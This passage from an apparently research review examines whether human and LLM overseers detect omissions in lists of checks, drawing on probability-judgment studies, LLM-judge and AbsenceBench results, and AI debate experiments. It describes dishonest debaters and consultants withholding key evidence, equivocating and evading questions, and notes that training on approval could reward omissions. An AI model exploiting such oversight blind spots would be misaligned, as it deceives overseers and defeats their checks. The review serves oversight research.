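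$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}.$$

Replacing a general description with a list of specific possibilities, known as unpacking, usually increases its support. If $H$ covers exactly the cases $H_1$ and $H_2$, which can't both be true, then

$$s(H) \leq s(H_1 \text{ or } H_2) \leq s(H_1) + s(H_2).$$

Unpacking can remind people of a possibility they had overlooked, and it can also make a possibility they had already considered more prominent.

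Suppose an overseer sees support of 6 for "the update is safe" and support of 2 for "something we haven't checked is wrong". The numbers are illustrative, and only their ratio matters. She judges the chance of an unchecked problem to be

$$\frac{2}{2 + 6} = 25\%.$$

A colleague then replaces the vague description with three specific ones: the update corrupts old records, it breaks another program, or something else unchecked is wrong. If she sees support of 2, 1 and 1 for these and adds them up, her estimate becomes

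$$\frac{4}{4 + 6} = 40\%,$$

although neither of them has learned anything new about the update.

Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, measure how much support possibilities lose when they are grouped into a general category. Their weight $w$ is the support for the category divided by the total support for its parts when listed separately. For the overseer, $w$ is 2/4, or 0.5. If grouping the possibilities made no difference, $w$ would be 1.

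The car data allow a rough estimate of $w$. Take the averages from the full tree as the support for each branch, and assume that pruning doesn't change the support for the branches that remain. On the first pruned tree the visible branches then have support of 0.533, and "all other problems" should have 0.468. The students' estimate of 14% implies that it had only 0.087, which gives

$$w = \frac{0.087}{0.468} \approx 0.19.$$

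The second group of students saw the other half of the tree, and their answers also give a weight of about 0.19. The mechanics' answers give about 0.35. So experience seems to help, but even the mechanics gave the unlisted causes only about a third of the weight those causes would have received if listed.

Koehler and colleagues also found that the weight depends on the evidence. They told 115 Stanford students and staff that a student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course the student had taken. The participants judged the probability of each major at separate points in the questionnaire. Since the student had exactly one of the four majors, the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but for all but seven participants they added up to more. The excess was larger for courses that seemed to fit all four majors, such as statistics, than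 for courses that fitted none of them well, such as modern physics.

Koehler and colleagues' explanation is that when people see a lot of support for one possibility, they think less carefully about what the alternatives contain. In their model,

$$w = 1 - b \, s(A),$$

where $b$ is a positive constant and $A$ is the possibility under consideration. Suppose four options have equal support. With a weight of 0.8, people judge each one to have a probability of

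$$\frac{1}{1 + 3 \times 0.8} \approx 29\%.$$

If new evidence makes all four look more plausible to the same degree and the weight falls to 0.6, the figure rises to 36%. The right answer is 25% in both cases.

The same thing might happen to an overseer who receives convincing answers to her three questions. As the case for release looks stronger, she may think less about what "something else could be wrong" might include. If so, correct answers would fail to reveal a missing subquestion and also make it harder to notice. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in Koehler and colleagues' experiments was reviewing a list of checks.

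### Doctors and auditors

People can know about a possibility and still give it too little weight. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a 22-year-old woman who had had pain in her lower right abdomen for 12 hours. Half the doctors estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". For the other half, the list also named appendicitis, pelvic inflammatory disease and pyelonephritis (a kidney infection).

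With the short list, the doctors gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. With the long list, they gave a total of 69% to the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together covered the same cases as "none of the above" on the short list. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one. Every doctor knows about appendicitis, so ignorance can't explain the difference.

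An incomplete list can affect decisions as well as estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students about a woman who had a fever and a headache and was taking steroids for lupus. Everyone read that many diagnoses were possible. When the description named only sinusitis as an example, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also named four more serious conditions.

The distortion seems to come from grouping several possibilities under a vague heading, since it disappeared when there were only two clear outcomes. Redelmeier and colleagues asked half of 149 other medical students for the probability that a heart attack patient would survive his stay in hospital, and the other half for the probability that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. If people simply overestimated whatever they were asked about, the total would have been above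 100%.

*Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003) reports a larger effect among experienced staff of large international accounting firms, who judged a hypothesis about a client more than twice as likely when the researchers divided it into four equivalent parts. In *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), unpacking also raised people's estimates of carbon dioxide emissions from travel, but it had no direct effect on switching from planes to trains.

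But unpacking doesn't always raise estimates. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski suspected that people interpret a general category narrowly, by thinking of its most typical members. They varied how typical the named example was and didn't find the effect that support theory predicts. If they are right, the benefit of adding a possibility to a list may depend on which one it is. This is a concern for safety reviews, where the missing possibility could well be unusual.

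### When an incomplete list looks better

In the studies so far, participants at least had a category for whatever the list left out. Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh (2022), in *Absence Makes the Trust in Causal Models Grow Stronger*, used diagrams without one. They asked 150 people in the United States to rate simple diagrams of the causes of eight familiar things, including grey hair and earthquakes. Some diagrams were complete. Others lacked the cause that people in a pilot study had mentioned most often (ageing, for grey hair) or least often (illness).

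Participants rated their trust in the complete diagrams at an average of 4.27 on a scale from 0 to 6. Trust fell to 3.95 when the most obvious cause was missing, so people did react when something they expected to see wasn't there. But trust rose to 4.50 when the least obvious cause was missing. Participants also rated the diagrams missing the least obvious cause higher than the complete ones for how easy they were to explain and how well they fitted what participants already knew. Ratings for believability and usefulness were slightly higher too, but those differences could have been due to chance.

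Omissions should lower trust, but here they raised it slightly. An overseer who has never thought about old records may find a list without them slightly more convincing than a complete one, because everything on the shorter list is familiar. Training an AI system on her approval would then reward such omissions. Kleinberg and colleagues didn't test this, and their participants rated diagrams about everyday subjects rather than making high-stakes decisions.

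Participants also excused the omissions. Kleinberg and colleagues later showed them each missing cause and asked why they thought it had been left out. When the cause was obvious, 29% of the answers were that whoever made the diagram didn't know about it. When it was less obvious, only 18% of the answers gave that reason, and 30% were that experts disagreed about the cause.

### Inventing a question and recognising one

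People may be better at assessing a possibility that someone else names than at thinking of it themselves. In the car experiment, people gave a branch roughly the same share when it was only named as when all its causes were listed. The doctors could judge how likely appendicitis was once they saw it listed.

Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018), in *Do People Ask Good Questions?*, found a similar difference with questions. Participants played a version of Battleship, a game in which ships lie hidden on a grid. They saw a partly uncovered board and could ask any question about the rest of it. The researchers calculated how much each question would reduce a player's uncertainty on average. People asked a variety of useful questions but rarely the most informative ones. When shown other people's questions, they were good at telling which were better.

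This difference matters for any method in which someone else, such as an AI assistant or an opposing debater, proposes the questions, because the overseer then only has to recognise a good one. In HCH, each copy of Hannah has to invent her own. The Battleship result therefore gives some support to the weak version of the factored cognition hypothesis, in which people only check the subquestions.

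Recognising a good question is easier than noticing that nobody has proposed it. A Battleship player who picks the best of ten questions doesn't learn whether an eleventh would have been better. The overseer is in the same position if an assistant offers ten checks and none of them concerns old records. The researchers could calculate the best question in Battleship because the set of possible boards is known, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a software update can fail.

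The participants in all these experiments answered questionnaires or played a game. They had no AI system to help or mislead them, and nobody chose the omissions to deceive them. An overseer with more time and more at stake might do better than the students did with the car, or worse if whoever wrote the list had learned which omissions people tend to miss.

Naming a possibility can also make people take it too seriously. Redelmeier and colleagues described a heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The average estimates for the four outcomes added up to 164%, and all four were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who explains why each way nuclear waste could escape from a salt bed is improbable. The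 audience comes away more worried because they hadn't realised so much could go wrong. An opponent in a debate could have the same effect on a judge by mentioning old records, even if the update handles them well.

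## Tests of language models: checking what is there and missing what is not

The overseer may be a trusted language model instead of a person, so it matters whether models also overlook what a list leaves out. The most direct evidence comes from medical notes. Some doctors use an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. The usual safeguard is an LLM judge, a second large language model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these judges can tell when a fact is missing.

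The researchers needed notes with exactly one known omission. They couldn't use clinicians' notes as the correct versions, because all 98 they checked differed from the transcript in important ways. Instead, they had language models list the facts in each transcript, corrected each note against its list, and then removed a single fact from a copy. This produced 293 pairs of a corrected note and a copy missing one fact. In another 202 pairs, the copy contains an added or altered fact instead.

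The main measure is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below its twin, with ties counting as half. If a judge scores the flawed note lower in four of ten pairs, the same in five and higher in one, it gets 0.65. A judge that gave every note the same score would get 0.50, which is chance level.

Fox and colleagues built eight judges from one model in the GPT family, one for every combination of three choices. They told some judges to check only whether the transcript supports everything in the note, and others to check also whether anything important is missing. Each judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and they asked it either once or eight times, combining the eight answers.

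| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Result on added or altered content | Result on omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
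| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Two of the designs showed the same pattern when the researchers reran them with a Gemini model.

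The last two columns show how a judge performs when it sees a single note with no twin to compare it with, as it would in a clinic. When a yes-or-no judge was told to look for omissions as well, the share of incomplete notes it flagged rose from 10% to 40%. But the share of complete notes it flagged also rose from 9% to 32%, and a clinic could hardly use a judge with so many false alarms.

More serious omissions were somewhat easier to detect. The best of the eight judge designs scored 0.683 when the missing fact was critical, 0.586 when it was supporting and 0.568 when it was peripheral. How much of the fact survived elsewhere in the note made a bigger difference. The same judge scored 0.690 when no trace remained, 0.607 when a fragment remained and 0.526 when the note still stated the fact in full somewhere else. In that last case, less information is lost because a careful reader could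 often find the fact, though usually under a different heading. Even when no trace remained, the judge scored far below the 0.939 it achieved on added or altered content.

Doctors may not have this weakness. In an experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. That was a different task, though, and people are bad at noticing missing branches in a fault tree.

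### Turning the transcript into a list of questions

Fox and colleagues first tried the obvious remedies. One commercial judge was instructed not to count omissions as errors. Deleting that instruction slightly lowered its result on omissions, from 0.518 to 0.505, and replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the result only to 0.556. An automated search for better prompts produced no gain that held up on new consultations. Giving a simple judge more room to reason raised its result from 0.570 to 0.670 on consultations kept back for testing.

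Dropping the question of whether anything was missing helped more. In the simplest version of the researchers' own method, a model reads the transcript without seeing the note and lists the important facts, about 39 per consultation. The judge then marks each fact "present" or "absent" in the note. This method scored 0.786 on the test consultations, while the best of the eight original designs scored between 0.53 and 0.65.

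The method worked by turning the source into a list of questions, but the list alone explains only about a third of the improvement. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge a similar list and still asked for one overall score, its result rose from 0.570 to 0.634. The remaining rise, to 0.786, came from requiring a separate answer about each fact. A judge that has to give one score can read a list of 38 facts and still overlook the missing one.

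The questions also have to be specific. G-Eval, a judge that scores the whole note on several general criteria, also uses decomposition, but it scored only 0.568 on omissions in the full set of pairs. A judge that wrote a checklist of about 25 items from the transcript scored 0.647, and one that checked about 62 facts scored 0.817. But the 62-fact judge also flagged 98.7% of complete notes, because no normal note records every detail of a consultation.

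Somebody therefore has to decide which facts matter and how to combine the answers. Averaging works badly because many minor facts that are present can outweigh a critical one that is missing. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, since one missing fact out of 38 barely changes the percentage. Fox and colleagues did better by having a model grade every fact for severity in advance and flagging a note if any critical fact was absent. On the test consultations, this rule caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission, while a threshold on the average caught 7.6% at the same false alarm rate.

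On the full set, the rule caught 24.6% of incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. Another method used less compute and checked for incomplete notes in one step. Its prompt, which came from the automated search, has the judge list the transcript's facts and check them one by one. The prompt had looked useless when the judge could not reason before answering, but with a larger reasoning budget it caught 36.9% of incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones.

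These are large improvements, but silence from either method still isn't very reassuring. Suppose that half of all notes lack something important. If the severity rule flags nothing, the chance that a note is incomplete falls only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.754}{0.5 \times 0.754 + 0.5 \times 0.973} \approx 0.44.$$

It falls to about 40% with the single prompt. An overseer would learn about as much by asking the weaker assistant in the earlier illustration, who named a real gap one time in five.

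The method based on a list of facts has its own weakness, which is detecting added or altered content. When Fox and colleagues combined its answers into a score, the result on such content was only 0.661. A note can include an invented examination and still contain every fact listed from the transcript, so every question on the list can still get the right answer. The missing subquestion is whether the note contains anything the transcript doesn't support, and the researchers recommend running a second judge to check this.

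These figures warrant caution because Fox and colleagues sell tools for evaluating AI systems, and their method resembles the way they built the benchmark, so the benchmark may have favoured it. They point out that a simpler fact-checking recipe with different prompts did about as well on the same pairs. They also showed a doctor ten notes on which their method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without saying which verdict came from which. The doctor sided with their method all ten times, but was a member of the research team.

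The error rates also changed on real notes. The researchers ran the severity rule on 261 notes from commercial scribes, and it flagged 52% of those with a verified omission and 22% of those without one. In 34 of the 45 flagged notes with a verified omission, it identified the correct missing fact. An overseer can act on a specific missing fact much more easily than on a low score.

### AbsenceBench

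The judges of clinical notes had to decide both which facts belonged in a note and whether they were there. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) removed the first decision by showing a model an original document and a copy with about a tenth of it deleted, then asking the model to list exactly what was missing. The deletions were lines from poems, numbers from sequences, and lines of code from sets of proposed changes on the website GitHub. The 4,302 problems averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each.

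Fu and colleagues scored the answers with the F1 measure, which combines two proportions. Precision, $P$, is the share of the listed items that really were missing. Recall, $R$, is the share of the missing items that the model listed. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Recall alone would be too easy to satisfy, because a model could score 100% by copying out the entire original. If a tenth of the document is missing, that answer has a precision of only 10%, so its F1 score is about 18%.

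These were some of the scores at release, in percent:

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

Mixtral would have done better by copying out every original. It got a perfect score on documents of the same length in a common test that asks models to find a sentence that doesn't belong, so length wasn't the problem. To compare the two tasks more directly, Fu and colleagues inserted foreign lines into poems and code changes as often as they had deleted lines. Three models scored about 99.5% at finding the insertions in the poems and at least 86% in the code.

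Their explanation involves attention, the mechanism that lets a language model use earlier parts of a text. Each piece of text has a "key", and the model finds relevant passages by matching a query against these keys. An inserted line has keys that can stand out, but a gap has no text and therefore no keys. The deleted line still has keys in the original, but the model has to check that nothing in the copy corresponds to it to discover that it is missing.

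To test this, the researchers marked each place in the copy where they had deleted something, and scores rose by 35.7% on average. That fits their explanation, but the markers also make the task much easier, because the model only has to look up what the original says at each marked place. An overseer couldn't use this remedy, because she would have to know where the gap was to mark it.

The models did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that several missing lines in a row are easier to recite than isolated ones. The result is a little worrying for oversight, where a list may lack only one question. Letting models reason before answering improved scores by 7.9% on average. It also used about 8,000 extra tokens, possibly because the models copied out much of the document to compare it line by line.

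The models all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. A program that compares two files line by line has long been able to solve this task almost perfectly, and it seems within reach of a newer model with time to check each line.

### When there is no original

The original in AbsenceBench contains every missing line, and the transcript for the clinical notes contains every missing fact, although somebody has to decide which facts are important. The overseer of the software update has three questions, but no document that lists the questions she should have asked.

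This affects the first step of the remedy that worked. Fox and colleagues tested their fact-extraction method on consultations they had written themselves, and it recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had listed from those consultations. This was possible because all the facts were in the transcripts. When an overseer asks a model to list everything that could make the update unsafe, the model has to supply the items from its own knowledge, and she has no similar way to count how many it left out.

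She might still get part of the benefit. A model could read the specification, the code and the reports on past failures, turn them into a list of specific risks and check each one. If an old report mentions an update that corrupted customers' records, the list will probably include the question about old records. But a risk that nobody has written about won't be in any of those documents.

Earlier research on decompositions written by models used questions with known answers. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) had a model split a question into subquestions, answer each in a separate context and combine the answers. They measured how often the final answer was right and how faithful the stated reasoning was, meaning how much the answer depended on it. For example, they cut the reasoning short or inserted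 a mistake, then checked whether the final answer changed. Answering the subquestions separately made the reasoning more faithful than ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

A model can be faithful to its stated reasoning even when its list of subquestions is incomplete. Suppose it approves the software update because of the three checks, and would reject it if any of them failed. It does well on a test of faithfulness because its verdict depends entirely on the stated reasoning, even though that reasoning never mentions the old records. Measuring accuracy would eventually reveal the problem if enough of the test questions had such gaps, but a wrong answer doesn't show whether a subquestion was missing or was answered incorrectly.

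Reppert and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, came closer to looking for the cause. They built programs out of many small calls to a language model, compared the results with known answers, and inspected the record of each failure to find the step that went wrong. They then improved that step, often by splitting it further. Accuracy at describing the placebo in a clinical trial rose from 25% to 65%.

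A developer could discover a missing subquestion this way, because if every step is right and the final answer is wrong, either something is missing or the steps were combined incorrectly. But Reppert and colleagues counted correct final answers, not missing subquestions, and the repairs depended on knowing which answers were wrong. An overseer deciding whether to release an update doesn't learn that her answer was wrong until customers have lost their records. She could use the method on past releases to improve her standard list, which would help with the kinds of failure that have happened before.

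### Answer keys, tests and rubrics

Developers increasingly have language models write the lists they use to grade other models, including answer keys, software tests and rubrics. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models produce such a list with how well they judge single items.

In the simplest experiment, a model was given 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". It either listed all the words that fitted or answered yes or no about each word separately. With Qwen2.5 models, F1 scores for listing rose from 0.26 for the smallest model to 0.48 for the largest, and scores for judging each word rose from 0.60 to 0.77. The prompt included all the words, so the models can't have omitted words because they didn't know the candidates. When the researchers asked three of the Qwen models to write the rule as a short program and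 ran the programs on the words, the scores were about 0.98 or higher.

Those results are for models that had to answer at once. Chen and colleagues also tested two newer commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. With reasoning off, GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 for listing and 0.93 for judging. With reasoning on, it scored about 0.98 on both, and Opus 4.8 scored almost as high. A model that can work through the candidates one at a time need not leave any out, but it needs a rule and a set of candidates, and a request for "everything that could make this update unsafe" provides neither.

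The experiments with software tests turned out differently. A test suite breaks down the question "does this program do its job?", since each test checks what the program does with a particular input. Models wrote suites from a short description of what a program should do. The suites by Qwen2.5 models accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. When they rejected a correct program, it was usually because a test had the wrong expected output or checked a requirement that the model had invented.

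However, the models had mostly chosen good inputs. Chen and colleagues took suites by one of the models and replaced each wrong expected output with the output of a program they knew to be correct. The suites that then accepted the correct program still rejected about 95% of wrong programs. So the models' tests covered useful questions but contained wrong answers, which is the opposite of the failure in the software update. It probably helped that the tasks were short programming exercises with descriptions that told the models what to test.

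A missing item is also harder to find when a model reviews someone else's list. Chen and colleagues planted mistakes in answer keys and asked models to check them. The models detected wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones, but some of those detections came from a tendency to object to any key. In the word-list task, the models objected to keys with wrongly included items 30 points more often than to correct keys. For keys with missing items, the difference was only 9 points, which could be chance. A developer who uses this kind of review to improve a list may remove bad items without adding the ones that are needed.

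Incomplete answer keys also reduce accuracy when they are used as rewards in training. When a model wrote the key for a task with an exactly defined answer, the trained model's accuracy was 1.9 points lower than with a complete key. The drop was small because the key contained 93% of the correct answers. On a task about synonyms, accuracy was 18.5 points lower, though the researchers measured this against a dictionary database that lacks some valid synonyms.

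If an answer key leaves out an acceptable answer, a good reply gets a low score, and somebody may notice. Leaving a criterion out of a rubric has the opposite effect, since replies that are bad in a way nobody checks get high scores that look fine. The harm that Chen and colleagues measured is therefore not a direct estimate of the harm from a missing criterion.

The medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives some evidence that models exploit what a rubric doesn't capture, but it varied only the rule for combining the criteria, so it doesn't isolate the effect of leaving one out. A cleaner test would remove one criterion from a rubric, train one model on the shortened rubric and another on the full one, and measure how much worse the first does on the removed criterion.

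The same design could test whether models can identify missing criteria. An experimenter would remove a criterion from a rubric, ask a model what is missing, and count how often it names the right one without also proposing many that don't matter. The results on answer keys suggest that a model reviewing the whole rubric at once would do badly. It might do better if it first wrote its own rubric without seeing the other and then compared the two item by item.

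### Asking critical questions

Researchers in argument analysis have tested whether models can come up with good questions when there is no original to compare against. Suppose someone argues that you don't need sunscreen because Dr Smith says it isn't necessary in May. A critic might ask whether Dr Smith is an expert in skin care, whether other experts agree, or what exactly Dr Smith said. These are called critical questions, and a bad answer to one undermines the argument.

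*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 13 teams built systems to write such questions. Each system had to write three questions about each of 34 short texts from real debates. A program compared every question with a hidden set of reference questions that people had labelled useful, unhelpful or invalid, and gave it the label of the closest match. For each team's best entry, people labelled the questions that had no close enough match. The score was the percentage of questions labelled useful.

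A question counted as useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the text. A question that would fit any text was invalid, so the equivalent of "you haven't considered everything" did not count. The winning system scored 67.6%, and the next two scored 62.7% and 59.8%. Two language models given only a simple prompt scored 52.9% and 44.1%.

Each system produced 102 questions, of which 69 were useful for the winner and 54 for the better simple prompt. The winner beat second place by only five questions, which could easily be chance. The strongest teams used GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, which were already about a year old, so newer models might well do better.

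The winning team's experiments show that their system fell short in choosing questions. Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025), in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, used one model to write eight questions per text and another to choose the best three. In tests with small open models on the competition's training texts, 59.3% of the chosen questions were useful, compared with 55.9% when three were picked at random and 93.5% when the team picked three using the correct labels.

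That last figure is less surprising than it looks, because if each of eight questions has a 56% chance of being useful, at least three will nearly always be useful. It is more striking that the second model chose hardly better than chance. People playing Battleship could recognise good questions better than they could invent them, but here the system already had good questions and failed to pick them out. An overseer who lets a small model shorten a long list of proposed questions could lose the important one.

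Larger models also had trouble judging usefulness. In *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025) asked several models to label questions for usefulness without showing them reference questions. The models' agreement with people never exceeded 0.1, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The task isn't easy for people either, as two human annotators agreed at 0.54. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet only had to match each new question to a reference question that asked for the same information, its agreement with people's matches reached 0.57. As with the clinical notes, the model did much better once it had specific items to compare.

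The reference questions came partly from theory. Many common forms of argument, such as an appeal to an expert, have a standard list of critical questions. In an earlier study, *Critical Questions Generation* (2024), the same two researchers found that these lists omit some valid questions. Models tended to add questions about evidence, consequences and definitions. Favero and colleagues also got more useful questions by combining the two sources. When they asked for some questions with the standard forms of argument in the prompt and some without, 62.4% of the chosen questions were useful, compared with about 57% with only one kind of prompt.

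Even the combined reference lists, with about 24 questions per text, left out useful questions. Automatic matching identified only 51 useful questions from the winning system, and people then found another 18 among those that had matched nothing. Some of these may have been reference questions worded differently, but Favero and colleagues had a similar problem in their own tests, where the program found no matching reference for more than a fifth of the questions.

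The competition doesn't measure completeness, because it scores only the questions a system asks. A system earns full marks for three good questions about minor weaknesses even if it leaves out the question that would defeat the argument. To measure completeness, the organisers would have to agree on the most damaging question for each text and count how often a system asks it. They would also need texts with no serious weakness, to see whether the system raises a false alarm.

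## Experiments with debates: do judges learn what they were not shown?

A debater, unlike the systems in the competition on critical questions, has a reason to look for the most damaging question, because asking it could win the debate. Researchers have run debates in front of human judges since 2019, and more recently in front of language models too. Nearly all of these experiments measured whether the judge picked the right answer, so the evidence on whether the judge learned of a question nobody had asked is indirect.

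### Physics debates between people

Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI took most of their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. One debater defended the correct answer and stayed honest, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The team wanted a format in which judges with ten minutes to read a debate would identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

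The first debates were exchanges of short free-text messages. The team planned to compare the judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before seeing any argument and after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. That last condition is close to what later researchers called consultancy. The team dropped the plan because paid online judges rushed the task, and because the debates didn't work reliably even with able, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. It then kept adjusting the rules and looking for ways to break them, so its reports mainly describe how debates went wrong rather than how accurate the judges were.

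A dishonest debater could often escape a question by ignoring it, pretending not to understand it or asking a new one. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections the debater had answered. An opponent who brings up old records achieves little if the proposer can change the subject. The team therefore made each round narrow the debate to a single disputed claim.

Narrowing the debate made another tactic more obvious: using a term with two meanings. In one debate, an iceberg containing a pocket of air floats in a tub, and the air escapes. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's displacement increases, so the tub overflows. The remaining ice does displace more water once the air has gone, but the ice and air together don't. The dishonest debater would use "the iceberg" to mean only the ice if the honest debater disputed the increase, and the ice and air together if the honest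 debater disputed the overflow. Honest debaters couldn't reliably explain this switch to a judge in a few hundred characters.

The team's answer was cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of its opponent saved from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what has happened since. In the iceberg debate, the honest side would ask the copy whether "displacement" covers the air. If the copy says no, the honest side attacks the step from increased displacement to the overflow. If it says yes, the honest side attacks the claim that displacement increases. If copies disagree, the honest side can show the judge the contradiction.

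People can't be copied, so the human debaters needed a substitute for a saved copy. If an opponent gave an unexpected definition, a debater could return to the point where the term first appeared, settle its meaning and redo the debate from there. Another plan was to put the question to a teammate who had left the room. Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help, but they based this on a handful of examples, not a controlled comparison.

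Cross-examination makes it harder to evade a question, but someone still has to think of it. Once the opponent of the software update suspects a problem with old records, it can ask an early copy of the proposer what the update does to them. The right to object to an argument's structure is more directly relevant to incomplete lists. In 2020 the team also added a standing question to every round, asking which answer was better given all the round's questions and answers. The team didn't count how often this saved an honest debater from losing.

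The experiments also produced the obfuscated arguments described earlier, whose faulty step neither side can find. Barnes played both sides of one debate. She based the dishonest argument on Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, and when she argued the honest side she was fairly sure that argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. The team later concluded that it could build arguments like this for every physics question it was studying. It also thought experts are justifiably confident of an answer much more often than they can write out an argument a layperson could check.

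### Stories the judge can't read

Barnes and colleagues had also tried debates about a text that only the debaters could read, but they preferred physics because its concepts were unfamiliar to the judges. Later researchers returned to hidden texts, which are useful for studying omissions. The judge knows only what the debaters tell her or quote from the text. If one debater leaves out the sentence that decides the question, the other can quote it. The researchers know that the evidence exists because people who read the whole text get the answer right.

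The earliest results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a long text write one convincing argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who hadn't read the full text were no more accurate with these arguments, though short extracts selected by people did help. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counterarguments, but judges again did about equally well with and without the arguments.

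The judges in those experiments could look at the passage for 90 seconds. Michael and colleagues suspected that the judges had learned as much from skimming it as from the arguments. In their own experiment, the judge never saw the passage, but she could question the debaters and continue the debate for as many rounds as she liked, so a debater always had to allow for another reply from its opponent.

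The researchers used questions about science fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters, and excluded any that one or two sentences of context could settle. Most people given only 45 seconds to look at the story had answered these questions wrongly. Nineteen people took part, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. Judges nearly always started close to 50–50.

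| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New text quoted per round (limit 500 characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

With human experts, judges were 10 percentage points more accurate in debates than in consultancies, and they decided sooner. Michael and colleagues estimated that the best achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were faulty or arguable. The difference in accuracy was narrowly statistically significant ($p = 0.04$), and the two conditions weren't perfectly matched, because the consultancies started months after the debates.

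They also scored judges on their confidence. A judge who ended up giving the right answer a probability of $p$, after choosing to continue $t$ times, scored

$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t.$$

A judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. Judges of human debates did better than this, averaging −0.89, but judges of human consultancies did worse, averaging −1.24. When a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge believed it 40% of the time.

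### Where the evidence went missing

Michael and colleagues labelled the causes of the wrong verdicts in human sessions, often giving a verdict more than one cause. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. At 74% accuracy, judges made about 25 mistakes in consultancies, so this happened in about 13 sessions.

Quoting more of the story didn't prevent it. Judges in human consultancies saw 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in human debates. A dishonest consultant can quote plenty of genuine text but omit the passage that matters, and there is no opponent to supply it. Careful questioning drew out the evidence in some sessions, but the judge had to guess what to ask about a story she hadn't read. The overseer of the software update has the same difficulty with old records.

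Having an opponent reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, or about 11 of 24, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. Key evidence therefore went missing in at least about 7% of all human debates, while a dishonest consultant withheld it in at least about 14% of all consultancies. The true rates may be higher because the researchers labelled only the wrong verdicts, and judges may have reached the right answer in other sessions without seeing the best evidence. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show how often one debater left something out and the other supplied it.

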